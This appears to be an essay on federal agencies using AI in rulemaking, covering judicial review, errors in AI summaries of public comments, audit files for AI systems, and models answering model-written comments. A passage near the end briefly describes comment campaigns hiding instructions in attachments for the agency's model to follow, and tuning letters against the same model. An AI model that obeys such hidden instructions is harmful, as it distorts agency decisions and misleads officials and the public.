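Federal agencies must be able to explain to a court the reasoning by which they reached their decisions. Bloomberg reports that former officials warn courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs the University of Florida's AI Academic Initiative Center, told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a similar concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

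Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and courts mostly judge the reasons an agency writes down, so the argument from opacity isn't very convincing by itself. The more practical danger is that a model's summary leaves out an important objection and the agency never answers it. Suppose staff read 500 comments by hand and find 40 significant points, two of which the model missed. If the full docket contains 200 such points and the model misses them at the same rate, about ten will go unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA*, one unanswered objection was enough to halt a federal plan. Tired staff miss points too, so the fair comparison is between the model's error rate and theirs.

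Participants in the GW discussion suggested letting AI sort, filter and summarise comments while people judge their substance. That is sensible, but the filter determines which comments those people see, so it needs testing as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, version and test results. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems properly. For comment analysis, the file could include the result of a hand check like the one above, which a judge could understand without knowing about neural networks.

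### When machines write and machines read

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a rulemaking in which a model drafts the proposal, analyses the comments and writes the replies, and an official reviews each draft before publication. This might look better than usual to the public, with longer explanations and more individual answers, but perhaps nobody at the agency would have read even the best comments in full. If models also wrote the comments, the procedure could become a pretence in which models reply to other models.

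Aida argues that writing a reply can change an official's mind, because someone who has to explain why an objection is wrong sometimes discovers that it is right. A manager can order staff to rebut every criticism, but one of them may develop doubts while doing so, whereas a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably just do it. The usual counterargument is that agencies are often committed to a rule long before they ask for comments, so little reflection takes place anyway. Aida accepts that this may be true, but expects AI to reduce reflection further. As a modest first step, she wants agencies to disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they use.

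An agency that can process a million comments in a day with an AI model is much harder to delay by flooding it with objections. But a campaign could test its letters on the same commercial model and keep the wording that the model summarises most favourably. It could also hide instructions in an attachment in the hope that the agency's model will follow them.

Ordinary commenters would lose detail. The warehouse worker types two lines about her shifts and the last bus, and a chatbot expands them into three pages on algorithmic management. The agency's model then summarizes the three pages as "commenter raises concerns about worker autonomy". The summary omits the bus even though both programs worked as intended, so she would have done better to send her original two lines.

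Agencies can encourage people to describe their own experience. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) already advises agencies to explain which kinds of comment are most useful and to put specific questions in their notices. A notice on scheduling software could ask workers to describe one shift that the software got wrong, and tell them that they can answer in any language and that the writing need not be polished. Someone could still use a model to invent an answer, so staff would need to contact a few of the people who submitted the answers they planned to rely on.
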